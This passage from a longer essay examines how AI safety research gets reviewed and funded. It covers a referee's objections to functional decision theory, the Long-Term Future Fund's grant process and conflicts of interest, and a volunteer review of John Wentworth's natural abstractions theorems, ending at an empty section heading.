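An academic co-author or a few friendly readers from philosophy could have caught most of this before submission. Years later, Schwarz told a commenter that the theory was also poorly received because of "the hubris with which it is usually defended".

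### Should the victim pay?

Schwarz also thought that the theory was wrong, but kept this separate from his criticisms of the paper. His main objection is that FDT gives "insane recommendations". He argues that a blackmail victim who can avoid ruin by paying $1 once, and who will never face a similar situation again, should obviously pay. FDT may recommend refusing because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, but the victim is already being blackmailed and no choice now can change that.

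The best reply is that this looks at the victim too late. Commenters on Schwarz's post argued that a strategy should be judged by everything that might have happened to a person who follows it, and that people who refuse do better by this measure. One commenter also corrected the example by pointing out that FDT does not refuse every demand, because its answer depends on how often the blackmailer makes a mistake.

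Some arithmetic makes this clear. Say that exposure costs $100,000 and the demand is for $d$ dollars. The blackmailer always targets people who would pay, and targets people who would refuse only by mistake, with probability $\epsilon$. Those who pay lose $d$, while those who refuse lose $100{,}000\,\epsilon$ on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing only if

$$\epsilon < \frac{d}{100{,}000}.$$

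Under FDT, one should refuse a demand for $1 only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than one in 100,000 of the people who would refuse. If the blackmailer is less accurate, FDT supports Schwarz's view that one should pay.

Schwarz accepted that the answer depends on the blackmailer's accuracy, but replied that the threshold does not remove the problem, because some blackmailers could be accurate enough to meet it. A few unlucky people who refuse would then still lose $100,000 to save $1. He had already granted that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT, but he doesn't think this makes refusing rational for someone already facing the demand. An engineer who wanted an agent that resists blackmail could also keep CDT and give the agent a sense of pride, since a proud agent would rather accept ruin than submit. Schwarz says that neither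 side can prove its case on this point from premises the other accepts. He was right not to reject the paper over this disagreement.

A gap in the theory is harder to defend. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so if it outputs "refuse", the statement that it outputs "pay" is false in the same way as a wrong sum. An agent using FDT has to suppose that false statement and work out what would follow. In ordinary mathematics everything follows from a falsehood, including that the victim is rich and that he is ruined. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the supposition should work in some more limited way, but they do not explain how and present this as the main open question for their theory. Schwarz suggested that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who refuses", which is at least possible. He could not see why Yudkowsky and Soares had not done this.

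MacAskill similarly concluded that, without an account of these suppositions, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

The open question is related to the work that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. To reason about what would follow if its own procedure gave a different answer, an agent needs sensible probabilities for mathematical statements, some of which are false, and this is a problem of logical uncertainty. Soares had made this connection in 2016 in reply to one of the advisers, who thought that a better account of "what if" reasoning would help with logical uncertainty, but that work on logical uncertainty would not help with "what if" reasoning. Soares argued that it does help, and reported that MIRI's progress on logical uncertainty had already suggested new ideas in decision theory, all at a very early stage. The connection explains why MIRI cared about both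 subjects, but it does not supply the missing account, which Schwarz was right to ask for.

### With an academic co-author

A related paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, fared better and was published in *The Journal of Philosophy* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). It also introduces FDT and tests it against CDT and EDT on a range of problems. Soares and Levinstein (2017) had presented it at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle, a meeting for philosophers who use mathematical methods. Ben Levinstein was an academic decision theorist with posts at Rutgers and the University of Illinois.

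In the 2017 abstract, both rival theories faced "fatal counterexamples", but in the 2020 version they faced only "counterexamples". Schwarz had wanted this kind of correction from Yudkowsky and Soares, though nobody outside the journal knows whether a referee asked for it. The theory has since become familiar enough as a rival to be mentioned in passing in other work. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024), published in *Philosophers' Imprint*, lists it among the theories that agree with EDT about a classic problem. Levinstein co-wrote both papers, so the mention is weak evidence of wider interest.

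A philosophy journal published a defence of FDT, so the theory itself was not the obstacle. This does not prove that the co-author's affiliation made the difference, because the papers were not the same, they probably went to different referees, and a trained philosopher would also have improved the writing and the treatment of earlier work. MacAskill read a revised version of the joint paper and still thought that FDT had deep problems.

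### What each reviewer had to decide

Schwarz, the journal referee, had a narrower job than the funder's panel because he only had to advise on one manuscript. He could believe the theory was wrong and still think the paper worth revising, because philosophers do not expect a referee to be convinced. He did not have to consider whether FDT would make any AI system safer or whether the researchers should get a salary to continue.

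Open Philanthropy's outside academics did something close to a journal referee's job when they checked proofs and judged novelty, although they couldn't require revisions. The advisers then had to judge a whole research agenda from a handful of papers, and Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky had to decide how much money to give. MIRI's past influence and the shortage of people in the field mattered at least as much to that decision as anything in the reviews. Because the journal and Open Philanthropy were making different decisions, the journal could reject a paper that its referee thought could probably have been published after more revision, and Open Philanthropy could fund about half of MIRI's budget while still doubting its research.

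## How the Long-Term Future Fund chose and assessed independent researchers

Independent researchers usually ask for $50,000 or less, compared with the $500,000 that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in 2016. From 2017 to 2026, many of these requests went to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations from people worried about threats to humanity's long-term future, and in later years mostly about AI. The fund belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking programme of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money. In 2026 EA Funds reported that the fund had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total.

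Asya Bergal chaired the fund from February 2021 until 2023. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she recalls that it was one of the first funders to make small grants to individuals, when few others did. She also replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. Larger funders were a poor fit for someone who wanted six months' pay. According to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* (2024), by one of the fund's managers, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants usually ranged from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, and other funders accepted applications only at certain times or wanted a long track record. The piece was an appeal for donations, so its author had a reason to play up the gap. But Bergal, who worked for Open Philanthropy while she chaired the fund, described much the same gap.

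### From application to vote

Managers first rejected applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak. The chair assigned each remaining application to one manager, the "principal investigator", who weighed the likely benefits, possible harms and cost, and often contacted referees. That manager scored the application from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the application succeeded if the average passed a threshold, as the Long-Term Future Fund explained to donors in 2023.

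The early managers discussed more of their decisions together. They settled the April 2019 grants by a mixture of independent voting and discussion until they agreed (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). By 2023 applications had multiplied, and a single manager assessed most of them, with Bergal giving a second look. The managers had other jobs and generally gave the fund 3 to 10 hours a week. Bergal thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

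Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, guessed that fund managers made explicit cost-benefit estimates for 5 to 20% of grants. More often they compared an application with a typical one near the funding threshold, or applied a view they had already formed about that kind of project.

Fund managers sometimes asked outside specialists for informal opinions. For one anonymous grant in biosecurity, Linchuan Zhang asked an academic in the field for frank comments, then checked the academic's reasoning with a second researcher. Both were positive. Zhang wrote in the fund's report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), that he still had to defer to them more than he would have liked. Donors could read only his summary of the two opinions.

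Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund generally preferred a grant that excited one manager and left the others neutral to one that everybody mildly liked, because the managers expected most of the good to come from a few big successes. The managers disagreed, for example, about a $99,330 application from Alignment Ecosystem Development, a small nonprofit that maintains websites for people entering AI safety. The lead manager strongly supported the grant. Two others looked at it in detail and were not convinced, partly because they worried that the group was taking on too many projects. The grant went to a vote and passed.

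Averaging scores has a similar effect. If the lead manager gives an application 5 and two colleagues each give it 2, the average is 3, which would have cleared even the high threshold of mid-2023. Averaging is a sensible way to look for rare successes, but it makes a grant weaker evidence about the research. An outsider learns that one informed person was keen on the grant and the others did not object strongly enough to stop it.

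### A year's pay for Adam Shimi

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report explains a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi in unusual detail. Shimi had finished a PhD in the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and wanted a year's pay to do independent alignment research. Since mid-2020 he had been working with Evan Hubinger of MIRI, who was also a guest manager at the fund by the time it assessed the grant. Another manager, Adam Gleave, led the assessment, and Hubinger took no part in the vote or the final discussion.

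Shimi proposed to work on goal-directedness, the property of behaving as though pursuing a goal. Researchers often argue about whether advanced AI systems will have it without agreeing on what it means. Gleave found the direction promising. He doubted that Shimi or anyone else would produce a definition that everybody accepted, but thought the attempt could expose hidden assumptions.

Gleave learned less from Shimi's earlier research. Shimi's papers had appeared at reasonable conferences, including one of the best in distributed computing, but had only six citations between them, and Gleave did not know the field well enough to judge them himself. He wrote that he relied mainly on his impressions of Shimi's recent work on AI. He singled out a literature review on goal-directedness, which he considered an excellent introduction with a useful classification of people's reasons for studying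 the subject.

Gleave was also wary of long stretches of independent research, because he thought few people work well in isolation. He was reassured that Shimi had already completed a PhD, wanted to join an organisation eventually, and had about an hour a week of mentoring from Hubinger. Gleave valued the mentoring for the accountability and second perspective it provided. He did not quote Hubinger's opinion of the research.

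The fund therefore awarded the grant on the strength of Shimi's past output, chiefly the literature review, and the mentor made a year of solitary work look less risky. Gleave was competent and did not answer to Shimi, so this was external review of a kind, but he was judging whether Shimi deserved a year's pay. The literature review contained no new theorem or experiment to check, and the goal-directedness research had not been done yet. The grant is therefore very weak evidence that any paper it funded is correct.

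In the same report, the Long-Term Future Fund announced $35,000 for John Wentworth to test his claim that different minds arrive at the same high-level concepts. Four of the six managers gave him the highest possible score, one gave a lower score, and one gave none. Hubinger, who led the assessment, found the project very exciting but said he would have supported Wentworth anyway because of his earlier posts. He thought researchers with a good record should have "a sort of tenure" so that they could follow ideas others did not find promising. He also said that two of his colleagues at MIRI, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, were very positive about Wentworth's work. His write-up includes opinions of the work but no mention of anyone checking the mathematics.

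Later that year, a private donor gave Wentworth another $50,000 on the fund's recommendation (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*). The fund also gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 to work as Wentworth's apprentice. Oliver Habryka, the manager who led on that grant, wrote that he had little information about Eziz but was excited about more people working with Wentworth. In this case, the mentor's reputation did decide the grant. In January 2024 the fund gave Wentworth a further $200,000. The four grants come to $330,000, and all of them depended to some degree on the same high opinion of Wentworth's research, so counting them as four separate endorsements would overstate the support for it.

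The managers paid at least once to get outside criticism of research. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid had worked on steering language models by adding to their internal activations, and the main results were already on LessWrong. The fund gave them $40,000 to have outside writers help turn the posts into academic papers, partly because the managers thought academic criticism would make alignment research more rigorous. When Zhang wrote his report in 2024, two preprints were public, but he believed no conference or journal had published either. The grant covered only the conversion into papers and was slightly larger than the report's average grant of about $38,000.

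### Acceptance rates and waiting times

The fund's acceptance rates look quite different depending on whether they include desk rejections. The table keeps the two apart.

| Period | Accepted, leaving out desk rejections | Accepted, counting desk rejections | Paid out | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2021 | 54% | not given | $2.08 million | 34 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 50.0% | 37.4% | $12.16 million | 327 |
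| May 2023 to March 2024 | 23.7% | 19.3% | $5.36 million | 141 |

The figures for 2021 come from Bergal and colleagues, and those for the next 16 months come from *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). For the last period, Zhang and colleagues give the counts behind the percentages. The managers accepted 159 of 825 applications, about one in five, or 159 of the 672 that remained after desk rejection. They later paid 141 of the 159 grants.

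Bergal also gives figures for periods that aren't in the table. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants (about 16%). From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants (about 30%). The second rate is lower than the 37.4% in the table for an overlapping period, perhaps because some of the 878 applications had been withdrawn or were still awaiting a decision.

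The Long-Term Future Fund told donors that applications had increased in number and quality while donations had fallen. The managers responded by raising the threshold for grants from 2.0 before November 2022 to 2.5, and then to 2.9 after July 2023. Zhang described a common kind of applicant, a recent graduate of a leading university with some evidence of interest in the field and a research proposal that the managers did not find especially compelling. He thought the median application of this kind would have just cleared the threshold in 2022 and narrowly missed it in early 2023. Because the same person with the same proposal could get a grant one autumn and a rejection the next spring, a rejection from this fund is even weaker evidence about the research than a rejection from NeurIPS.

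The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 waited 29 days for a decision. Bergal also gave a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history, raised by a few very long waits. She blamed the delays on part-time managers with no formal accountability to one another, and accepted a fair share of the blame herself for increasing the number of applications.

The fund also published its reasons less often. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, says that grantees could by then opt out of public reports. Bergal later stopped requiring detailed write-ups because the managers were overwhelmed. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked the fund to publish nothing about them. Bergal thought that making more good grants was worth the loss of openness. That may have been right for the fund, but for most grants after 2021 outsiders can see the recipient, the sum and a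 line about the purpose, and nothing like Gleave's account of what he had read and what he could not judge.

### What became of the early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out how the fund's earlier grants had turned out. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager of the fund that year, had suggested the exercise. Sempere took the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, which contained 28 grants and gave the grantees at least two years to produce something. He skipped five grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest.

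For each of the others, he searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, compared what he found with the purpose of the grant, and put the result in one of five categories. He mostly did not contact the grantees, partly to save time and partly to see how much an outsider could learn without asking.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
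| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Another six, which received more than a third of the money, had unclear results. If all six had gone well, the figure would be 74%. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing at first, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. When he followed up some of the unclear grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a search that found nothing did not prove that a grantee had done nothing.

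Sempere wrote an assessment of every grant he covered but published only two, as examples. One was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere called this more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the videos had led viewers to become researchers or donors. The other was a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser reported that the grant had kept it open until it could support itself financially. Sempere, who does not read Russian, had to rely largely on the organiser's account.

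He showed the rest to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He kept it from the public because a bad review might distress people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, or lead others to treat them badly. He also considered his judgements speculative and thought that a mistake could do a grantee disproportionate harm. These are good reasons, particularly when grantees are individuals with no institution to support them. But outsiders cannot check his totals, because they cannot see which grants he marked "not successful" and dispute those ratings.

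A review like this can show whether grantees produced visible work, and it gave the managers at least a rough idea of how often their grants failed. It does not show whether the work was correct, because Sempere did not check proofs or rerun experiments. His categories also depend on what he expected, so a modest project that met modest expectations counts the same as an ambitious one that met high expectations. He did not look at the applicants the fund had turned down, so nobody can tell from the review whether the managers were good at choosing or whether most applicants would have done about as well with the money. Commenters also pointed out to him that the fund had changed a good deal by 2021.

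The managers had trouble judging results even when they could see them. Zhang described work by Logan Smith, Hoagy Cunningham and others on sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, as among the most meaningful advances in AI safety of 2023. The fund had supported both researchers. A senior figure in the field who read a draft objected strongly, arguing that similar work from the AI company Anthropic at about the same time was much more valuable because only Anthropic's work provided enough evidence for other researchers to build on. Zhang and colleagues published the objection. Zhang found it plausible but not overwhelming, and admitted that he lacked the technical expertise to settle the question.

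### When funders and researchers know one another

In the November 2026 essay *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the field more broadly. He was responding to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, which called on AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He traced the careers and funding of people in those organisations. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He compares this to an oil company paying its own inspectors through a charity.

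Bak-Coleman uses a test from METR, one of the evaluators, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. He does not try to show that any particular evaluation was wrong. He expects critics to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold theirs, and answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions.

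He writes about the oversight of companies, where a biased evaluator could let a dangerous product through. A biased grant to an independent researcher mostly wastes money, but the ties are similar. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money for much of its history and employed its chair. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor, gave the fund $675,000 in 2021 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work. That year the two funds agreed to share the cost of a grant to a new academic laboratory. A researcher with money from several of these sources may have persuaded fewer independent people than the number of funders suggests.

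One former manager of the fund, replying to Bergal in 2023, had become sceptical of a system that "moved money primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". The manager thought the fund had recruited from too narrow a group, and wanted it to have full-time staff with more support, even if they had less expertise.

The best defence of relying on acquaintances is that they know things an application leaves out. One manager estimated that assessing a stranger properly took at least five extra hours, often ten, for interviews and references. A part-time manager could do that for only a few people a month. Hubinger probably knew more about Shimi's abilities than anyone else at the fund, and a rule against all personal ties would have excluded that knowledge. But relying on acquaintances also puts a good researcher whom nobody knows at a disadvantage, even if the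 managers don't intend it.

The fund's main safeguard against conflicts of interest was recusal. For example, Gleave and Habryka stayed out of the decision on a podcast by Daniel Filan, and the fund published a note saying so. For one anonymous grant in 2021, the managers asked for a second opinion from someone outside the fund, Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI, who thought the grant looked "pretty solid". From August 2023, the managers also distanced the fund from Open Philanthropy.

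Recusal removes one vote but does not address the views and friendships that the remaining managers share with an applicant, and the fund did not always apply it consistently. In late 2021 Shimi received another $17,355, and Bergal and colleagues list Hubinger, who had stayed out of the first decision, as the evaluator of the second. The short entry includes no recusal note or information on whether the mentoring had ended. There may have been a good explanation, and the sum was small, but by METR's test a reasonable outsider would trust the second decision less than the first.

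### Who reviews independent researchers now

The Long-Term Future Fund announced in 2026 that it was closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives several reasons. Other funders had begun making grants in large numbers, the managers had other work they considered more valuable, and some of the grants they were keenest on, including ones to individuals, were legally complex and risky for the parent charity. The managers chose not to pass on the fund's name because they believed its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

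About a quarter of the remaining money, roughly $0.9 million, went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It has a full-time head and expects most grants to be under $150,000. EA Funds promises quick replies and quarterly reports that include reasons for a representative sample of grants, which would address two of the complaints about the old fund. The launch announcement doesn't describe any outside technical review.

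The former managers kept control of the other $2.8 million or so and planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka had recently started. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each donor chooses one or more evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. If several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The method comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It allows a project to do well because one evaluator ranks it very highly and one rich donor follows that evaluator.

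Habryka ran the platform and also helped direct the old fund's money through it. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, the platform waived its usual 5% fee on that money. A commenter welcomed the waiver but saw a bigger risk that it couldn't address, which was bias in who gets the grants, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing.

The older funders also rely mainly on their own chosen judges. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund let its recommenders evaluate every eligible application in its main round. Some former Long-Term Future Fund managers continue at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where a lead manager and colleagues still score applications from −5 to +5, according to that fund's *Our grantmaking process*. Other reviewers then check the approved grants, but mainly on matters such as charity law. On the website Manifund, people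 post proposals publicly, and individual donors or "regrantors" choose among them. Any specialist can therefore object to a proposal, but *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* warns that there is no guarantee that anyone able to fund a project will evaluate it.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recruited outside academics when it examined MIRI. For a small grant, a funder might instead pay one specialist to spend a day or two reading the applicant's best paper and publish a signed opinion of it. At $1,000 a review, the Long-Term Future Fund could have done this for all 141 grants in its 2023–24 report for $141,000, or 2.6% of what it paid out.

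## A volunteer review of John Wentworth's natural abstractions work

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers thought highly of John Wentworth's research, but when they explained their grants they did not mention anyone checking his mathematics. In March 2023 three early-career AI researchers, Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner, volunteered a long review that checked some of it.

### The hypothesis

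Wentworth publishes mainly on LessWrong, in many posts that build on one another. He uses "abstraction" to mean a summary that leaves out most of the detail. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but can ignore the motion of each hair, because noise swamps that information before it could make any difference. A person or a robot watching the cat would have the same reason to track its position and ignore its hairs. In the Topos Institute's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth proposes that most human concepts are abstractions of this kind, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same ones.

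If Wentworth is right, AI alignment becomes easier, meaning it is easier to get AI systems to pursue what people want. For example, if a trained network had a simple internal representation of human values, researchers might only have to make it the system's goal. If he is wrong, they may have to work much harder to make AI systems use human concepts at all.

The evidence on convergence was mixed in 2023 and still is. Different image-recognition networks often learn similar features, but Chan had just co-written a study in which networks with the same design and training data learned different representations of a simple mathematical task. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes the extent of convergence as unclear, though most results show some convergence between models trained for similar tasks.

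### From scattered posts to nine claims

Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023) spent most of *Natural Abstractions* restating Wentworth's views before criticising them. Jenner wrote most of the text and broke the hypothesis into claims. Lang and Chan each wrote out a full proof of one of Wentworth's theorems. Lang did his part through SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers where Wentworth had been a mentor.

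Wentworth met the reviewers, commented on drafts and told them where his views had changed. They confirmed their understanding with him but put their own opinions and criticisms in a separate section. His help made the review more accurate and, judging by their criticisms, does not seem to have made them hold back.

The reviewers found that people sometimes conflated two claims. The first is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The second is that those abstractions can be described mathematically as functions of redundant information, which an observer can recover from many different parts of a system. The speed of a turning gear is redundant, unlike the velocity of a single atom, because any small patch of the gear reveals it.

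The reviewers split these further, into nine claims. For example, minds might all use the same limited stock of information but divide it differently. One mind could track a gear's speed and its temperature separately, while another tracked only some mixture of the two. Wentworth's hypothesis also requires the information to come in fairly distinct pieces, and none of his theorems addressed that. A reader who accepted the obvious claims, such as that good summaries of the world exist, could see which of the bolder ones still lacked support.

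### The telephone theorem

The review covers Wentworth's telephone theorem, which he named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. In a project update he summarised it as "All information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run", and added that only quantities exactly equal in two parts of a system can conserve information perfectly. Elsewhere he cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a large system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary, one made up of comparatively few numbers.

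The formal statement concerns a Markov chain $X_0 \to X_1 \to X_2 \to \dots$, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In the game, $X_0$ is the original message and $X_t$ is what player $t$ hears. Define

$$f_t(X_t) = P(X_0 \mid X_t),$$

the probabilities that player $t$ should give to each possible original message. The theorem has two parts. The summary $f_t(X_t)$ keeps everything that $X_t$ reveals about $X_0$, and as $t$ grows, $f_t(X_t)$ converges in probability to some limit.

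The proof uses mutual information, written $I(X_0;X_t)$, which measures how much $X_t$ reveals about $X_0$. This quantity can never rise along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough down the line, then, for any number $\epsilon > 0$ and any later player $t+k$,

$$I(X_0;X_t) - I(X_0;X_{t+k}) = I(X_0;X_t \mid X_{t+k}) < \epsilon.$$

Someone who knows what player $t+k$ heard would therefore learn almost nothing more about the original message from player $t$, so the two players must assign nearly the same probabilities to what that message was. Wentworth had published a reasonably detailed sketch of the argument, and Chan turned it into a full proof, which confirmed the theorem.

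The reviewers objected to what Wentworth and his readers concluded from the theorem. Their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023), points out that the theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary. If every player repeats an encyclopaedia perfectly, the "summary" is as long as the original.

The surviving quantities also need not be exactly equal anywhere along the line. Suppose the message is "yes" or "no" and the players' error rates are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, halving each time. The last player hears the right answer at least 98% of the time, however long the line is. But each player should be slightly less confident than the one before, so no two neighbours hold exactly the same probabilities. Wentworth had given this a section in his original post but left it out of the later summary, which many people probably read instead.

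The theorem also describes only the infinite limit. If every player makes an error 1% of the time, the message eventually disappears, but the tenth player still gets it right 91% of the time, and the hundredth 57%. Most useful concepts are like the message at the tenth player, which the theorem doesn't cover. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy.

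### What Wentworth conceded and what he disputed

Wentworth replied to the review's criticisms in its comment section. He fully agreed that the theory had to cover finite distances and called this a major focus of his recent work. He also accepted that he had gone too far in calling the claim about low-dimensional summaries "basically proven". He wrote that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had relied on intuitions from physics that arguably fail in general.

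Wentworth also agreed that the theory did not cover how a mind encodes its abstractions. The reviewers gave the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled text contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. An AI system could likewise contain every human concept in a form that no human could extract, and the concepts would still count as shared under his theorems.

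The reviewers and Wentworth disagreed about the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always both to the left of some point or both to the right. Either particle's position is enough to determine which side they are on, so that information is redundant. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, but the redundancy can vanish in that description. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into parts. One reviewer answered that a centre of mass is a reasonable description, and that many small local changes of description can add up to a large one. Wentworth's reply is plausible for everyday objects, but he had no theorem to back it, so it did not resolve the objection.

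The reviewers agreed that it matters a great deal for alignment whether AI systems learn human concepts. They doubted that Wentworth's theory was the best way to find out, because researchers who study the insides of networks were already making progress on the question. Wentworth thought this research worked only for small and simple parts of networks. He also thought people would see the need for a theory of abstraction only after repeatedly trying and failing to solve the underlying problems themselves. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and much the same was true of Yudkowsky's defence of MIRI's work in 2016.

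The lack of experiments worried the reviewers more, since Wentworth called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim. He had announced a project to test it almost two years earlier, and three times in 2021 he had expected to run experiments soon. He had tried a few but not written them up. An attempt to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, basically failed, while a narrower attempt on an image generator went well. The reviewers proposed using pictures of handwritten digits to test whether the smallest summary that makes the pixels independent of one another amounts to the digit and the handwriting style, though they warned that their design had serious problems. Wentworth liked the idea but said he ran experiments to inform himself, not to produce an impressive, defensible proof.

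He defended his informal writing in the same way. He argued that academics spend too much effort making their work hard to attack, and that it is a mistake to formalise an idea before finding the right formalism. The reviewers had some sympathy with this but thought that precision helps people reach true results faster. A single counterexample can disprove a formal claim, but when a claim has several possible readings, a critic has to refute each one.

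In one post, Wentworth wrote that he was ignoring certain subtleties and "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". The telephone theorem had been public for about a year and a half before Chan wrote out the proof. Lang and colleagues noted that no mathematician had done the same for most of the claims about redundant information. They also reported that Wentworth had told them about errors in two proofs, one of a first theorem on redundant information and one he had mentioned in a 2022 update. He thought there was an 80% chance that the second result was itself false.

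### Natural latents

Two months after the review, Wentworth (2023) proposed a replacement for the telephone theorem as the foundation of his work in *The Lightcone Theorem*. He was already working on several of the gaps, so the review may not have caused the change. He and his collaborator David Lorell then developed a theory of "natural latents". In *Natural Latents: The Math*, they said the theory could handle approximation, a major piece that had been missing.

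A latent is a variable that someone uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent $\Lambda$ natural over two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

The temperature of a gas is approximately natural over two well-separated chunks of it. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one chunk from the other. Suppose Alice thinks in terms of temperature, while Bob makes the same predictions about both chunks using a different concept that also satisfies mediation. Bob's concept must capture all the information the chunks share. That includes the temperature, so Bob's concept determines it,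 and Alice can express her concept in terms of his. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that among concepts satisfying mediation, only natural latents have this guarantee.

This is much easier to review than the posts of 2021, because the definitions are exact and the theorem holds for finite systems with stated errors. It leaves some of the 2023 criticisms unanswered. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. They prove that a translation exists but not that anyone could compute it. Wentworth also told a commenter that the theorem can fail if Alice and Bob make only approximately the same predictions, as a human and an AI system presumably would.

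### A proof that lasted a few months

Wentworth and Lorell had used two definitions of a natural latent. The one above is the "deterministic" definition. Under the looser "stochastic" definition, both observations must give the same information about the latent but can leave its value uncertain. The March 2025 version of their paper used the looser definition and needed an awkward extra condition. They later called that version "mediocre" in the forum post of *Natural Latents*.

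In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. They published their own proof that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and expected basically all their later work on the subject to build on it. Commenters congratulated them, and one posted a helpful summary but said they had read only the recap at the start.

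Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty but decided to study the proof instead. They report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026) that they found a fatal flaw in one step after about 20 hours, then spent several more days making sure. The step was supposed to increase the error by at most a small multiple, but with Lorell's help they found cases in which the increase had no limit. Wentworth and Lorell marked the proof as invalid. Their translation theorem did not depend on the proof, but they could no longer say that using the stricter definition lost no generality.

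Lang and colleagues had predicted that precise claims would be easier to refute, and they were right in this case. Three people needed a long essay in 2023 to work out what Wentworth was claiming, but in 2025 two people could find the broken step in a stated theorem and settle the matter with counterexamples.

Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. In numerical searches on small cases, the deterministic error was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic error. Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with AI language models and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. His proof shows that the deterministic error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic error. This bound is weak in practice, since a stochastic error of 0.001 bits would allow a deterministic error of nearly 1.8 bits, and a yes-or-no concept holds at most one bit. Contributors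 have since reduced the factor to 96.

Lorell described the argument as unfit for human readers, but a reviewer does not have to follow it, because Lean checks the proof. The reviewer still has to check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what the author intended. One reader had independently written a formal version of the same conjecture, and connected Lorell's proof to that version. This is strong evidence that the theorem is true and that Lorell stated it correctly, but it is no evidence that real minds use natural latents.

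### What such a review costs

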